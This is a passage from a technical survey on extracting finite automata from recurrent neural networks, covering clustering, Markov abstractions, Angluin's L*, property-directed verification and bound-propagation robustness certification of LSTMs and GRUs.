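Recording c as well as h doubles the number of coordinates, so for an LSTM with 100 units, a grid that cuts each coordinate in two has about 10⁶⁰ regions. The coordinates also have very different ranges, because h stays between −1 and 1 while a counting cell can reach the hundreds and dominate every distance that k-means computes. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation helps. The cosine rule ignores the length of a vector. If one counting cell dominates, vectors with counts of 100 and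 500 point in almost the same direction, and the rule merges them.

For an LSTM that counts, Merrill and Tsilivis suggest extracting an automaton with counters instead, but leave that to future work.

### Markov chains and other graded models

A network trained on real data rarely moves between groups deterministically. A researcher can record how often each successor follows a given group and symbol, instead of forcing a single successor. The simplest such model is a Markov chain, which assigns a probability to each transition between states.

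*A Quantitative Analysis Framework for Recurrent Neural Network* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepStellar, a tool that builds a Markov chain from an LSTM or GRU. DeepStellar projects the network's hidden states onto k principal components, divides the range of each component into m intervals, and counts the transitions between the resulting mᵏ cells as the network runs on its training data. If 30 of the 40 recorded steps out of a cell lead to one particular cell, that transition has probability 0.75.

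Du and colleagues used the cells to detect adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. Their detector compares the cells that an input visits with those visited by ordinary inputs that get the same answer. The table shows how well this separated altered inputs from normal ones, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect:

| Grid | Cells | LSTM for images, one attack | Speech recogniser (bidirectional LSTM) |
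|---|---|---|---|
| 3 components, 10 intervals | 1,000 | 90.1% | 89.3% |
| 3 components, 80 intervals | 512,000 | 96.6% | 50.0% |

The finer grid improved detection for images but made it useless for speech, probably because even normal recordings then shared almost no cells. No grid size suits every network, so the user has to try several on held-out data.

The same cells can guide testing. DeepStellar alters images slightly and keeps the variants that reach new cells. With an image LSTM, it found 87,596 variants that caused a wrong answer, compared with 2,219 for random alteration. With a GRU, the figures were 69,777 and 19,738. But the chain's transitions carry no input symbols, so the chain cannot show whether the network accepts a particular string or support claims about the network's language.

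*Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) extracts a probabilistic automaton from LSTMs and GRUs with 512 units. The method groups the hidden states by k-means, but treats the clusters as symbols instead of states. Each input becomes a sequence of clusters, and the method builds a prefix tree of these sequences. It then merges two nodes if they end in the same cluster and every continuation has a similar probability from both. One cluster can therefore become several states if what follows it depends on how the network reached it. The method starts with two clusters and adds more until the automaton agrees with the network as often as the user requires.

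In one film review, the network's hidden state stayed in one cluster for the words "film", "rival" and "live", then moved to the other at "fine" and remained there. The state that the automaton reached gave an 85% probability that the review was positive, which it was.

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which an automaton and its network give the same answer. On two collections of film reviews, Dong and colleagues' probabilistic automata averaged 89% and 96%, against 64% and 62% for automata that keep only the most common transition. The probabilistic automaton reads the clusters that the network visits, so it can classify a text only after the network has processed it. Its input also includes the cluster of the last hidden state, from which the network computes its answer. High fidelity here means that the clusters preserve the information relevant to the answer, but the automaton might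 still be unable to predict the answer from the words alone.

Weighted automata go further and attach arbitrary numbers to transitions. Such an automaton keeps a vector v, multiplies it by a fixed matrix for each symbol it reads, and scores the string by multiplying the final v by another fixed vector. Merrill and Tsilivis cite work by Lacroce and colleagues that infers weighted automata from recurrent networks by spectral learning, a technique based on linear algebra. Two states are enough to keep a count. If v is (1, n), the matrix for a can turn it into (1, n + 1) and the matrix for b into (1, n − 1), so a weighted automaton can imitate a counting LSTM cell. But v can take infinitely many values, which makes a weighted automaton harder to check than an ordinary one, which is always in one of finitely many states. Even for probabilistic automata, as the previous section noted, no algorithm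 can decide whether some string exceeds a given probability.

### Automata for numeric inputs

A sensor reading can take so many values that an automaton can't have a transition for each. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle label each transition with a box, which consists of an interval for each coordinate of the input. The user first divides the input space into classes, such as negative and non-negative numbers. The method then builds a prefix tree in which inputs of the same class share a transition. For example, if two sequences start with 1.4 and 3.39, those inputs share a transition labelled [1.4, 3.39].

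Each state of the tree also stores a box around the hidden states that occurred there. The method merges two states if they have the same output and the centres of their boxes point in nearly the same direction, much as in Merrill and Tsilivis's rule. A poor choice of classes can show up early, when two recorded sequences pass through the same classes but get different outputs. The division is then too coarse, and the user has to refine it.

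Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle tested simple networks on the Tomita languages and on numeric versions that replace one letter with numbers from 0 to 10 and the other with negative numbers down to −10. In the corrected version of the paper, the automata have one to four states and agree with the networks on 100% of test strings in both benchmarks. The workshop version had reported agreement of 63% to 99% on the numeric languages, with up to 43 states. The difference came from programming errors in merging and minimisation and from faults in training the networks.

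The perfect scores come from an easy case. All seven numeric languages depend only on whether each number is negative, so dividing the inputs at zero turns each language back into one with a two-letter alphabet. For a real sensor, the relevant thresholds may be unknown, and finding them could be the hardest part of the task.

### Does the automaton describe the network?

Any finite sample of states can be divided into groups, so extracting an automaton proves little by itself. In *Fool's Gold* (1994), Kolen argued that extraction can produce illusory finite-state descriptions. He attributed this to sensitivity to initial conditions and to measurements that reduce a continuous state to a few discrete values.

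A simple network with two ReLU units shows what sensitivity does. It can compute

s → 2·ReLU(s) − 4·ReLU(s − 0.5)

which doubles s up to 0.5 and then folds the result back, so that s stays between 0 and 1. Divide this range into any even number of equal cells. Each step stretches a cell to twice its width, so it covers two cells, and every cell has two possible successors. A finer grid does not help. Two states that differ by 0.0001 can differ by 0.1 after ten steps, so states in the same small cell may have quite different futures.

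The choice of grouping affects the extracted automaton even when the network is perfectly regular. Suppose the hidden state cycles through four points P, Q, R and S. Grouping P with R and Q with S gives two states that alternate. If P is grouped with Q and R with S instead, each group is followed half the time by itself and half the time by the other, the same frequencies as a fair coin toss. Putting each point in its own group gives a cycle of length four.

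The network's outputs limit this freedom. A correct automaton must classify every string as the network does, and if the network's language is regular, all correct automata reduce to the same minimal one. Kolen's objection is therefore strongest against claims that the groups are the network's own internal states, or that an automaton that fits a sample will also fit longer strings.

Conversely, Casey (1996) proved in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* that a recurrent network that performs a finite-state computation robustly must organise its state space to mimic the states of the minimal automaton. According to *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, the network's states must form separate closed regions, each with a non-empty interior, so no region can be a single point.

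Suppose noise can move the full state by up to δ in any direction at each step, and the network still classifies every string correctly. If two prefixes need different answers after some continuation, noise cannot bring the network to the same state after both, because the continuation would then give both the same answer, and one would be wrong. The sets of states reachable after the two prefixes are therefore disjoint. Each set contains a ball of radius δ, because the noise can push the state in every direction.

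This reasoning uses only the full state and the step function, so it also applies to gated networks. In a GRU, it also limits the number of regions, because the state stays between −1 and 1 apart from the noise. With one unit and δ = 0.1, about ten regions fit. This limit does not apply to an LSTM, because its cell state has no fixed range.

Kolen's and Casey's claims are compatible, because Casey's theorem assumes that the network computes the language correctly, under noise, at every length, and Kolen doubts that assumption. If it holds, the right groups exist, although a particular grid or clustering may still fail to find them. The theorem does not guarantee such groups for a network that drifts, counts or amplifies small differences. The parity GRU above would fail the assumption if its odd value kept falling.

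A partial check is to run the network from many hidden states in one group on the same long continuations and compare the outputs, first without noise and then with a small random change to the hidden state at every step. If the outputs disagree, the group does not correspond to a single automaton state. Agreement covers only the continuations and amount of noise tested.

### What trained networks' groups look like

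Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, tested whether the states of a known minimal automaton can be read from a network's hidden states. They trained recurrent networks (they do not name the type of unit) on about 500 random regular languages whose minimal automata had up to 14 states. They then trained a classifier to predict the automaton's current state from the hidden state.

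The classifier's accuracy was not very high, and it fell as the automata grew. Nonlinear classifiers did no better than linear ones. But when Michalenko and colleagues merged a few of the automaton's states into "superstates", a linear classifier could identify the superstates with over 90% accuracy. For a simplified language of email addresses, the first merger joined two states that each read a run of letters, but at different places in the address. For a language of dates, the mergers mostly joined states at the same position in the string.

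This seems to conflict with Casey's theorem. For any two states of a minimal automaton, some continuation is accepted from one and rejected from the other, so a network that treated the two states as one would misclassify a string. The likely explanations are that the hidden states differ too slightly for the classifiers to detect, or that the networks are wrong on strings outside their training data. Michalenko and colleagues trained on 1,000 strings per language and required only a certain accuracy, so the theorem's assumption may well have failed. In either case, an automaton built from the visible clusters would be too coarse. Merging states in this way can only add strings to the language, so the automaton could accept strings that the network rejects.

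van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, followed the formation of states during training. They trained a simple ReLU network with 100 units on the parity of all strings of up to ten symbols, and extracted an automaton after every pass through the data, treating hidden states within a small distance of each other as identical. The automaton first grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training string. Then states began to merge. Once enough had merged for the automaton to become finite, errors dropped suddenly at every length, and the trained network was correct on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

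The proposed explanation is that the network's answers vary continuously with its hidden state. If two prefixes need the same answer after every continuation, and the network answers correctly after one of them, moving the other prefix's hidden state towards the first's also moves its answers towards the correct ones. Training therefore tends to bring the two hidden states together. In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs that merged needed the same answers after every continuation. Merging required enough training data and small initial weights. Without them, the network fitted the training strings as a tree and did no better than chance on strings of 100 symbols.

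Many pairs that could have merged did not, so the final automaton had far more than two states until minimisation reduced it to the parity automaton. A large number of groups therefore doesn't show that extraction has failed. Treating hidden states a small distance apart as identical is a weaker point, because slow drift within that distance could still add up over very long strings. van Rossem and Saxe found similar results with tanh units and on random regular languages. Their theory assumes only that the network is smooth and flexible, which should include LSTMs and GRUs, but they did not test gated networks.

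These mergers continue after a network's test accuracy has reached 100%, which affects when to extract. Merrill and Tsilivis compared the same simple network after 2 and 20 passes through the training data for the sixth Tomita language. It made no errors at either point, but extracting the correct automaton took far fewer strings after 20 passes.

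## Learning an automaton by questioning the network, and checking properties on it

Grouping hidden states requires choosing a setting in advance, such as a grid size, a number of clusters or a tolerance for merging. In query learning, an algorithm instead picks strings, runs the network on them, and builds the smallest automaton that fits the network's outputs, adding a state only when some string shows that it is needed.

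### Angluin's algorithm

Dana Angluin published the standard algorithm, L*, in 1987. It learns an unknown regular language from a "teacher" that answers two kinds of question. A membership question is whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence question is whether a proposed automaton, the hypothesis, accepts exactly the language. If not, the teacher must give a counterexample, a string that the hypothesis misclassifies.

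L* keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row is labelled with a prefix and each column with a suffix, and each entry records whether the language contains the prefix followed by the suffix. Two prefixes with different rows must lead to different states, because there is a suffix that produces a string in the language when added to one prefix but not the other. L* treats prefixes with equal rows as the same state until a new suffix gives them different entries.

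Some prefixes stand for states, and the table also has a row for each of these main prefixes extended by one symbol, which supplies the transitions. Before L* proposes a hypothesis, the table has to meet two conditions, defined here much as Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, define them:

- Closed: every extension has the same row as some main prefix. If one does not, a transition would lead to an unknown state, so L* makes that extension a main prefix.
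- Consistent: if two main prefixes have equal rows, so do their extensions by the same symbol. If not, one state and symbol would lead to two different states, so L* adds a suffix that separates the two prefixes.

### A three-state example

For example, L* can learn the language of all strings of 0s and 1s in which the number of 1s is divisible by 3. The table starts with the empty prefix and the empty suffix. The language contains the empty string and 0 but not 1. The row for 1 is therefore "no", which matches no main prefix, so the table is not closed and L* makes 1 a main prefix. The new extensions 10 and 11 are also outside the language, which closes the table. The first hypothesis has two states and accepts only strings without 1s.

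The teacher can refute this with 111. Angluin's original version adds the counterexample and all its prefixes as main prefixes, which brings in 11 and 111. Now the table is inconsistent. The prefixes 1 and 11 both have the row "no", but one more 1 turns them into 11, which is outside the language, and 111, which is in it. L* therefore adds the suffix 1 as a second column:

| Prefix | Role | In the language? | In the language with 1 added? | State |
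|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | main | yes | no | A |
| 1 | main | no | no | B |
| 11 | main | no | yes | C |
| 111 | main | yes | no | A |
| 0 | extension | yes | no | A |
| 10 | extension | no | no | B |
| 110 | extension | no | yes | C |
| 1110 | extension | yes | no | A |
| 1111 | extension | no | no | B |

The table is closed and consistent, and its three different rows give the correct automaton. A 0 leaves every state unchanged, and a 1 leads from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. L* used two equivalence queries and membership queries on 14 different strings.

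Many implementations add only a suffix of the counterexample instead of all its prefixes. Every main prefix then has a different row, so the table cannot become inconsistent.

If the teacher always answers correctly, L* finds the smallest automaton for the language. The work grows polynomially with the number of states, the alphabet size and the length of the longest counterexample. Being able to choose the questions matters because, as *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) notes, finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of examples is NP-hard in general.

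### The question that a network cannot answer

Running a trained classifier on a string answers a membership question. An equivalence question concerns infinitely many strings. No algorithm can answer it for recurrent networks in general, so every practical method replaces it with a weaker check.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, compare the hypothesis with a second, rougher automaton that they build from the network's hidden states:

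1. Divide the state space into regions, starting with a single region.
2. From the network's starting state, follow every symbol to see which region comes next. The first hidden state found in a region determines that region's output and transitions.
3. Follow the same strings through the hypothesis, and note which of its states each region corresponds to.
4. If the network and the hypothesis give different outputs for one of these strings, return the string to L* as a counterexample.
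5. If one region corresponds to two states of the hypothesis, find a suffix that separates those states, and run the network on both strings with the suffix added. If the hypothesis is wrong about either, that string is a counterexample. If it is right about both, the region is too coarse, so split it and start again.

Suppose L* has proposed the three-state automaton above, and the hidden states after 1 and after 11 fall into the same region. The hypothesis puts 1 in state B and 11 in state C, and the suffix 1 distinguishes these states. If the network rejects 11 and accepts 111, the hypothesis is correct on both strings and the region needs to be split. If the network rejects both, 111 is a counterexample to the hypothesis.

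Each split after the first adds only one region. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, draws a curved boundary around the hidden state that caused the conflict, leaving a wide margin. For the first split, Weiss and colleagues halve the space along each of the ten coordinates that differ most, creating up to 1,024 regions. Without this larger split, the search might accept a very small, wrong automaton. To help prevent this, the user also supplies one string that the network accepts and one that it rejects. For LSTMs, *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2022) joins h and c into one vector, so the regions divide the full state.

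Every counterexample from this search is real, because the network has processed the string. The search is less reliable when it accepts an automaton, because it judges each region by one hidden state, and another state in that region might behave differently. Weiss and colleagues state that agreement between the two automata does not guarantee that either matches the network.

### What the method found in trained networks

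Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer GRU on each of the seven Tomita languages and extracted the correct automaton from each network in under two seconds. They then trained 27 LSTMs and 27 GRUs on random languages whose smallest automata had five or ten states. Within a 30-second limit, 36 of the 54 extractions produced exactly the target automaton. Most of the others timed out with an automaton that still agreed with the network on over 99% of test strings. In one case, the search accepted a two-state automaton for an LSTM trained on a five-state language. Judging by the average for its group of three networks, that automaton was right on only about 79% of strings.

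Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM to recognise balanced brackets, using strings of brackets and letters with brackets nested up to 11 deep. No finite automaton recognises balanced brackets at every depth, so the extraction could continue indefinitely. Each hypothesis was correct up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. After 400 seconds, the automata had reached depth 8 for both networks, compared with depth 2 for the GRU and 3 for the LSTM when the counterexamples came from random strings. The extraction also found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepts, although the GRU had classified all of its roughly 44,700 training strings correctly.

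According to Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), the learning algorithm L* needs fewer rounds than KV, another learning algorithm. But KV builds an n-state automaton over n rounds, which makes it easy to stop early once the network's behaviour turns out not to be regular.

Three more networks had classified every training string and all 2,000 test strings correctly. A small automaton is enough for each of the languages they were trained on, yet every extraction ran into its 400-second limit, because the networks had learned something more complicated:

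| Intended language | Network | Last automaton | A string the network wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple e-mail addresses | LSTM | 134 states, little better than chance on the training strings | 25.net |
| letters with the digits 1 to 5 in order | LSTM | 118 states, over 99.9% agreement | aca11 |
| flat lists such as [S,N] | GRU | 441 states, 100% agreement on sampled strings | [0,F |

For the digit language, L* proposed the correct automaton after 9.5 seconds. Someone who knew the intended language might have stopped there and concluded that the LSTM had learned it, but another 85 seconds of searching found the counterexample aca11. For the e-mail network, random sampling was given the same 400 seconds and found nothing beyond the string supplied at the start.

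L* adds a state only when the network treats two prefixes differently, whereas a grid or clustering can create surplus states. An automaton with 441 states therefore means that the GRU distinguishes at least 441 kinds of prefix, far more than the list language requires.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues replace the support vector machine with a flat boundary halfway between the two conflicting hidden states, which takes much less computation. They tested it on LSTMs and GRUs with 16 units and allowed ten seconds per network. On all strings up to a fixed length, the automata agreed completely, to two decimal places, with 25 of 27 LSTMs and 23 of 27 GRUs. One failure was on an LSTM that had learned to tell with 99% accuracy whether the fifth symbol from the end is a 1. The smallest automaton for that language needs 32 states, one for each combination of the last five symbols. The extraction stopped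 at 28 states, and the resulting automaton agreed with the network on only 68% of strings.

Recent work on state-space models mostly goes in the other direction, from automaton to network. In *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026) learned finite controllers both with L* and by training state-space models. The models needed orders of magnitude more data than L* and did not recover the controllers' states. Setting a model's starting weights from a learned automaton made later training two to five times faster. They also prove that a linear state-space model can reproduce any finite automaton. However, each input in their construction already encodes the automaton's current state along with the symbol, so the proof is no reason to expect an automaton inside a trained model.

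### Random testing and its guarantee

A simpler substitute for the equivalence question needs only the network's outputs. Draw N random strings and accept the hypothesis if the network agrees with it on all of them. If the true rate of disagreement is ε or more, the chance of seeing no disagreement is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is below e^(−εN). To keep that chance at or below γ, it is enough to take

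N ≥ ln(1/γ)/ε

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.01, this gives 461 strings. If the network and the hypothesis agree on all of them, we can say with 99% confidence that they disagree on less than 1% of random strings.

L* asks several equivalence questions, and each one is another opportunity to accept a wrong hypothesis. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, therefore use a formula that goes back to Angluin. After n earlier equivalence questions, the number of strings is

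N = (ln(1/γ) + (n + 1) ln 2)/ε

This allows error probabilities of γ/2, γ/4, γ/8 and so on, which never add up to more than γ. With ε = γ = 0.0005, the first question takes 16,589 strings and the eleventh takes 30,452.

The guarantee covers only strings drawn the same way as the test strings. Khmelnitsky and colleagues' basic sampler stops with probability p before each symbol and otherwise adds a random letter. With p = 0.1, the average length is 9, and only about one string in 38,000 has 100 or more symbols. A network could be wrong on every string that long and still pass the test with ε = 0.0005. This matters for LSTMs that count, since their errors often appear only on long strings.

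Rare classes cause a similar problem. The alphabet of the e-mail language has 38 symbols, so only about one random string in a million ends like an address. An automaton that rejects everything would almost certainly pass the test, even if the network recognised addresses perfectly.

One remedy is to use the hypothesis to choose the test strings. *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, does this with conformance testing, a software engineering technique for checking a system against a model of it. The method needs no access to the hidden state.

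### Checking a property while learning

Often the aim is to check one property, which doesn't require a complete automaton of the network. The property can be written as a second automaton, the specification, which accepts every string that the network is allowed to accept. For the e-mail network, a useful specification is a two-state automaton that accepts exactly the strings containing an @.

The specification need not describe the intended language exactly. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) give the example of XML documents. No finite automaton recognises the language of XML documents, but one can check that a matching closing tag appears somewhere after every opening tag. Robustness can be checked in the same way, because the strings within a given number of edits of a known string form a regular language.

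Khmelnitsky and colleagues' property-directed method checks the specification on every hypothesis that L* proposes:

1. Run the hypothesis and the specification side by side and look for a string that the hypothesis accepts and the specification forbids. Both are finite, so this search is exact and covers strings of every length.
2. If there is such a string, run the network on it. If the network accepts it, report a violation. If the network rejects it, the counterexample is spurious, so return it to L* to correct the hypothesis.
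3. If there is no such string, test the network on random strings, looking for one that it accepts and the hypothesis rejects. Return any such string to L*. If none turns up, report that the property holds.

For example, if a hypothesis for the e-mail network accepts 25.net, step 1 finds this string, which has no @, and step 2 confirms that the network accepts it too. The method can then stop, even if the hypothesis is poor in other respects.

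Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones. Statistical model checking tests random strings directly against the specification. Extracting first means learning a complete automaton and then checking it, here with the version of L* that uses random testing, so the comparison does not cover Weiss and colleagues' search. The benchmark had 30 LSTMs, trained on random automata with up to 30 states, and 138 specifications. Each run had ten minutes:

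| Method | Violations found | Mean time | Mean length of counterexample | Mean number of strings run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| statistical model checking | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| extracting first | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| property-directed | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

The property-directed method was the fastest, and its final automata had 26 states on average, compared with 319 when the automaton was extracted before checking the property. Its counterexamples were ten times shorter than those from plain sampling, which makes them much easier to understand.

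But plain sampling found more violations, so the property-directed method missed at least 13. If the mean time of 21 seconds includes runs that hit the time limit, there were at most four such runs, and in at least nine cases the method reported that a property held when sampling had found a violation. This does not contradict the guarantee, which permits violations that are rare enough. The plain sampler was also allowed far more strings, about 16.6 million at these settings according to its formula, ln(2/γ)/(2ε²).

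How strings were chosen in step 3 had a large effect. In a separate comparison with a five-minute limit, generating strings from the hypothesis found 109 violations, in 38 seconds on average, while choosing letters uniformly at random found 94, in 89 seconds on average. A search guided by strings that the network scored close to the threshold found only 30.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues also tested networks that recognise possible chains of contact between people, as in tracing an infection. The specification allowed only contacts that occur somewhere in the data. On all seven networks, the property-directed method found a chain of two people who had never met, using an automaton with two states. It took 0.41 seconds on average, compared with 0.48 seconds for plain sampling, so when violations are this common, the main benefit of the automaton is a shorter counterexample.

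### From one failure to a family

A loop in the hypothesis can help find more violations once one is known. In one of the random benchmarks, the network accepted the string abcee, which the specification forbade. In the hypothesis, the letters abce led from the starting state back to itself. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated these letters between 1 and 100 times before the final e, and the network accepted all 100 of the resulting strings, all of which the specification forbade.

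To automate this, they look for loops in the combined automaton, whose states are pairs of a hypothesis state and a specification state. Going round such a loop returns to the same pair, so each repetition gives another string that the hypothesis accepts and the specification forbids. They then only need to check whether the network accepts these strings. They report a "faulty flow" if it accepts more than 20 of the 100 strings, and they found one for 81 of the 109 violations.

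A faulty flow points to a systematic error, such as a pattern that the network ignores, and can suggest what to add to the training data. It does not prove that the network fails for every number of repetitions. The automaton returns to the same state after each loop, but an LSTM's cell state may drift or act as a counter, so the network's output may change after a hundred repetitions or far fewer.

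### What a pass means

A reported violation is certain, because the network has accepted a forbidden string. A pass combines an exact result with a statistical one. The hypothesis satisfies the property on strings of every length, but the network does so only as far as the two agree. Any forbidden string that the network accepts must be one that the hypothesis rejects, so

P(network accepts a forbidden string) ≤ P(network accepts and hypothesis rejects) < ε

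where P refers to the distribution of the test strings, and the last inequality holds with confidence 1 − γ. If the equivalence check was Weiss and colleagues' comparison of regions, a pass has no such bound until someone adds a random test.

Statistical model checking gives the same guarantee without an automaton. Learning an automaton helps find violations quickly and explain them, but it does not strengthen the guarantee when a network passes. Passing a robustness check is also weak evidence about the checking method. In Khmelnitsky and colleagues' robustness experiments, every network passed under every method, so the results compare only the methods' speed.

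For short strings over a small alphabet, exhaustive testing can replace the statistical step. A two-letter alphabet gives only 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, and running the network on all of them settles any claim about its outputs up to that length. The 38 symbols of the e-mail language already give about 3 billion strings of exactly six symbols.

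## Bounding every run of a fixed length

A verifier can check a claim about short strings of symbols by running the network on every one. It can't do this for an audio recording if each number may shift by any amount up to ε, because even one time step then has infinitely many versions. Bound propagation can prove that none of them changes the classification by carrying a set that contains them all through the network, step by step, and checking the scores at the end. The method is sound but not complete, and it succeeds only if the set stays close to the values the network can actually produce.

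### What an interval forgets

The simplest set gives every quantity its own interval. For example, an LSTM computes the product σ(x)·tanh(y) whenever a gate scales a squashed value. If x lies between 0 and 2 and y between −1 and 1, the sigmoid lies between 0.50 and 0.88 and the tanh between −0.76 and 0.76, so the product lies between −0.67 and 0.67. *RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) computes such intervals from the corners of the range. Since the sigmoid is never negative, the lowest product occurs at the lowest y and the highest at the highest y.

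This interval is the exact range of the product alone, but it doesn't record how the product depends on y. If y is 0, the product must be 0, yet the interval still allows anything up to 0.67.

The loss becomes visible when a later calculation uses y again. If the network then computes the product minus 0.5y, separate intervals give ±0.67 for the product and ±0.5 for 0.5y, so the result is bounded by ±1.17. The real range is only about ±0.18, because the product and 0.5y rise and fall together.

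### A plane above and a plane below

Linear bounds keep most of this connection. For a function of one variable, such as tanh, the verifier draws one line above the curve and one below it. The product depends on two variables, so its graph is a surface, and the bounds are planes. On the ranges above, this pair is valid:

−0.08x + 0.45y − 0.07 ≤ σ(x)·tanh(y) ≤ 0.08x + 0.45y + 0.07

Subtracting 0.5y now cancels most of the 0.45y:

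| Bounds used for the product | Range of the product minus 0.5y |
|---|---|
| interval | −1.17 to 1.17 |
| two planes | −0.28 to 0.28 |
| none (actual values) | −0.18 to 0.18 |

The interval is still worth keeping, because the planes are looser at some points. At x = 2 and y = 1, the upper plane reaches 0.68, slightly above the interval's limit of 0.67.

In speech recognition, keeping the connection lets a verifier certify more recordings. Before a recording reaches the network, software converts the sound wave into frequency strengths using squares and logarithms. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents a verifier called Prover that uses linear bounds for these operations too. Replacing these bounds with intervals reduced the share of spoken digits that Prover could certify from 86% to 61% at a perturbation of −90 decibels,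 and from 70% to 20% at −80. Even at −80 decibels, the louder of the two, the largest change is only one ten-thousandth of the recording's peak.

### Substituting back to the input

Planes become useful when the verifier chains them together. In the one-unit LSTM of the first section, an unknown error d between −1 and 1 gave the input gate a pre-activation of −d and the candidate one of 1 + d. Separate intervals could only show that the new cell value stays below 2.61, although it never exceeds 2.29. With x = −d and y = 1 + d, a valid upper plane is

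σ(x)·tanh(y) ≤ 0.18x + 0.20y + 0.21

Writing x and y in terms of d gives 0.41 + 0.02d, which is at most 0.43. The old cell value contributes 1.905, so the new value is at most 2.34. This proves the limit of 2.5 without splitting the range of d.

For a whole sequence, the verifier starts from the result it wants and works backwards. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, wrote this out for simple networks, LSTMs and GRUs. In a simple network, the score of the correct class minus that of a rival is a weighted sum of the last hidden state's coordinates, plus a constant. To find a lower limit for it:

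1. Replace each coordinate of the hidden state by its lower line if its weight is positive, and by its upper line if its weight is negative.
2. Each line is a multiple of a pre-activation plus a constant. Replace the pre-activation by its definition, Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b, which involves no approximation.
3. The result is a weighted sum of the current input and the previous hidden state. Repeat from step 1 until only inputs and the known starting state remain.

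The difference between the scores is then at least

w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + wₖ·xₖ + r

where the vectors w and the number r come from the substitutions. If every number in the sequence may shift by up to ε, the smallest value of this expression is its value on the original recording minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. If that is positive for every rival class, the classification is robust.

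A verifier can prove more by bounding the difference between two scores than by bounding each score separately. For example, if one score is 3 + s and the other is 2 + s, with s anywhere between −1 and 1, their ranges (2 to 4 and 1 to 3) overlap, although the first score is always higher by 1. Ko and colleagues compared separate bounds for the two scores, whereas Prover starts from the difference and substitutes back.

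An LSTM needs more replacements per step. Replacing the hidden state σ(o)·tanh(c), where o is the output gate's pre-activation, gives terms in o and c. The cell value c is the sum of two products, σ(f)·cₜ₋₁ and σ(i)·tanh(g), and replacing these gives terms in f, i, g and cₜ₋₁. The four pre-activations depend on the input and hₜ₋₁, while cₜ₋₁ is traced back separately. With 32 units and four steps there are 384 products, each bounded by two planes. A GRU also produces products of a sigmoid with a tanh and of a sigmoid with a state value, because 1 − σ(z) equals σ(−z).

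The planes depend on the ranges of x and y, so the verifier must compute those ranges first. It works through the sequence from the start, and at each step substitutes back to the input to find the ranges of that step's pre-activations.

The same technique extends to networks that are part of a longer pipeline. A system that reads text in photographs may produce one letter or blank for each slice of the image and then delete blanks and repeated letters, so different letter sequences can give the same word. *STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) carries plane bounds through such pipelines, which contain LSTMs, and then checks that every letter sequence the bounds allow still gives the original word.

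### Why gates are the hard part

When ReLU, sigmoid or tanh is applied on its own, a short formula gives the best line above or below its curve. Ryou and colleagues point out that no such formula exists for the products in an LSTM, whose surfaces are neither convex nor concave.

The product σ(x)·y, which scales the old cell value, is saddle-shaped at every point. It curves upwards in one direction and downwards in another, so a plane that touches it inside the range also cuts through it. A valid bounding plane can therefore touch the surface only along the edge of the range and must leave a gap in the middle. By contrast, a line above a concave curve can touch it at the midpoint.

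The gap also grows quickly with the range. For σ(x)·tanh(y) on the ranges above, the two planes are about 0.30 apart at the centre, and no valid pair is noticeably closer there. Halving the width of both ranges around the same centre reduces the smallest possible gap there to 0.09. A loose bound on the hidden state therefore makes the next one looser still, because it widens the ranges of the next step's gates, and wider ranges force the planes further apart.

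Intervals can even grow while the network itself settles down. Consider an LSTM unit whose forget gate is fixed at 0.9, whose other two gates are practically 1, and whose candidate is tanh(−h):

new c = 0.9c − tanh(tanh(c))

Near zero this is roughly 0.9c − c, so each step shrinks a disturbance to a tenth of its size and reverses its sign. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of c as independent and adds their widths, which nearly doubles the range at each step. After five steps, an uncertainty of ±0.01 becomes ±0.25, although the real disturbance is about one ten-millionth. Back-substitution keeps both terms as multiples of the same c, so they mostly cancel, leaving about −0.1c.

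Interval bounds also ignore that a GRU's new state is a weighted average of the old state and the candidate. If the old state and the candidate both lie between 0.5 and 1, and the update gate lies between 0.2 and 0.8, intervals bound each of the two products by 0.8 and their sum by 1.6. The verifier can cap this sum at 1, but an LSTM's cell state has no such limit.

### Longer sequences

Experiments on handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection show the effect of sequence length. Ko and colleagues cut each image into slices, which the network read one after another. For LSTMs with 32 units, they searched for the largest ε that their method could prove safe when every slice may change, and compared it with the smallest change that an attack needed to alter the answer:

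| Steps | Largest ε proved safe (average) | Change the attack needed (average) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

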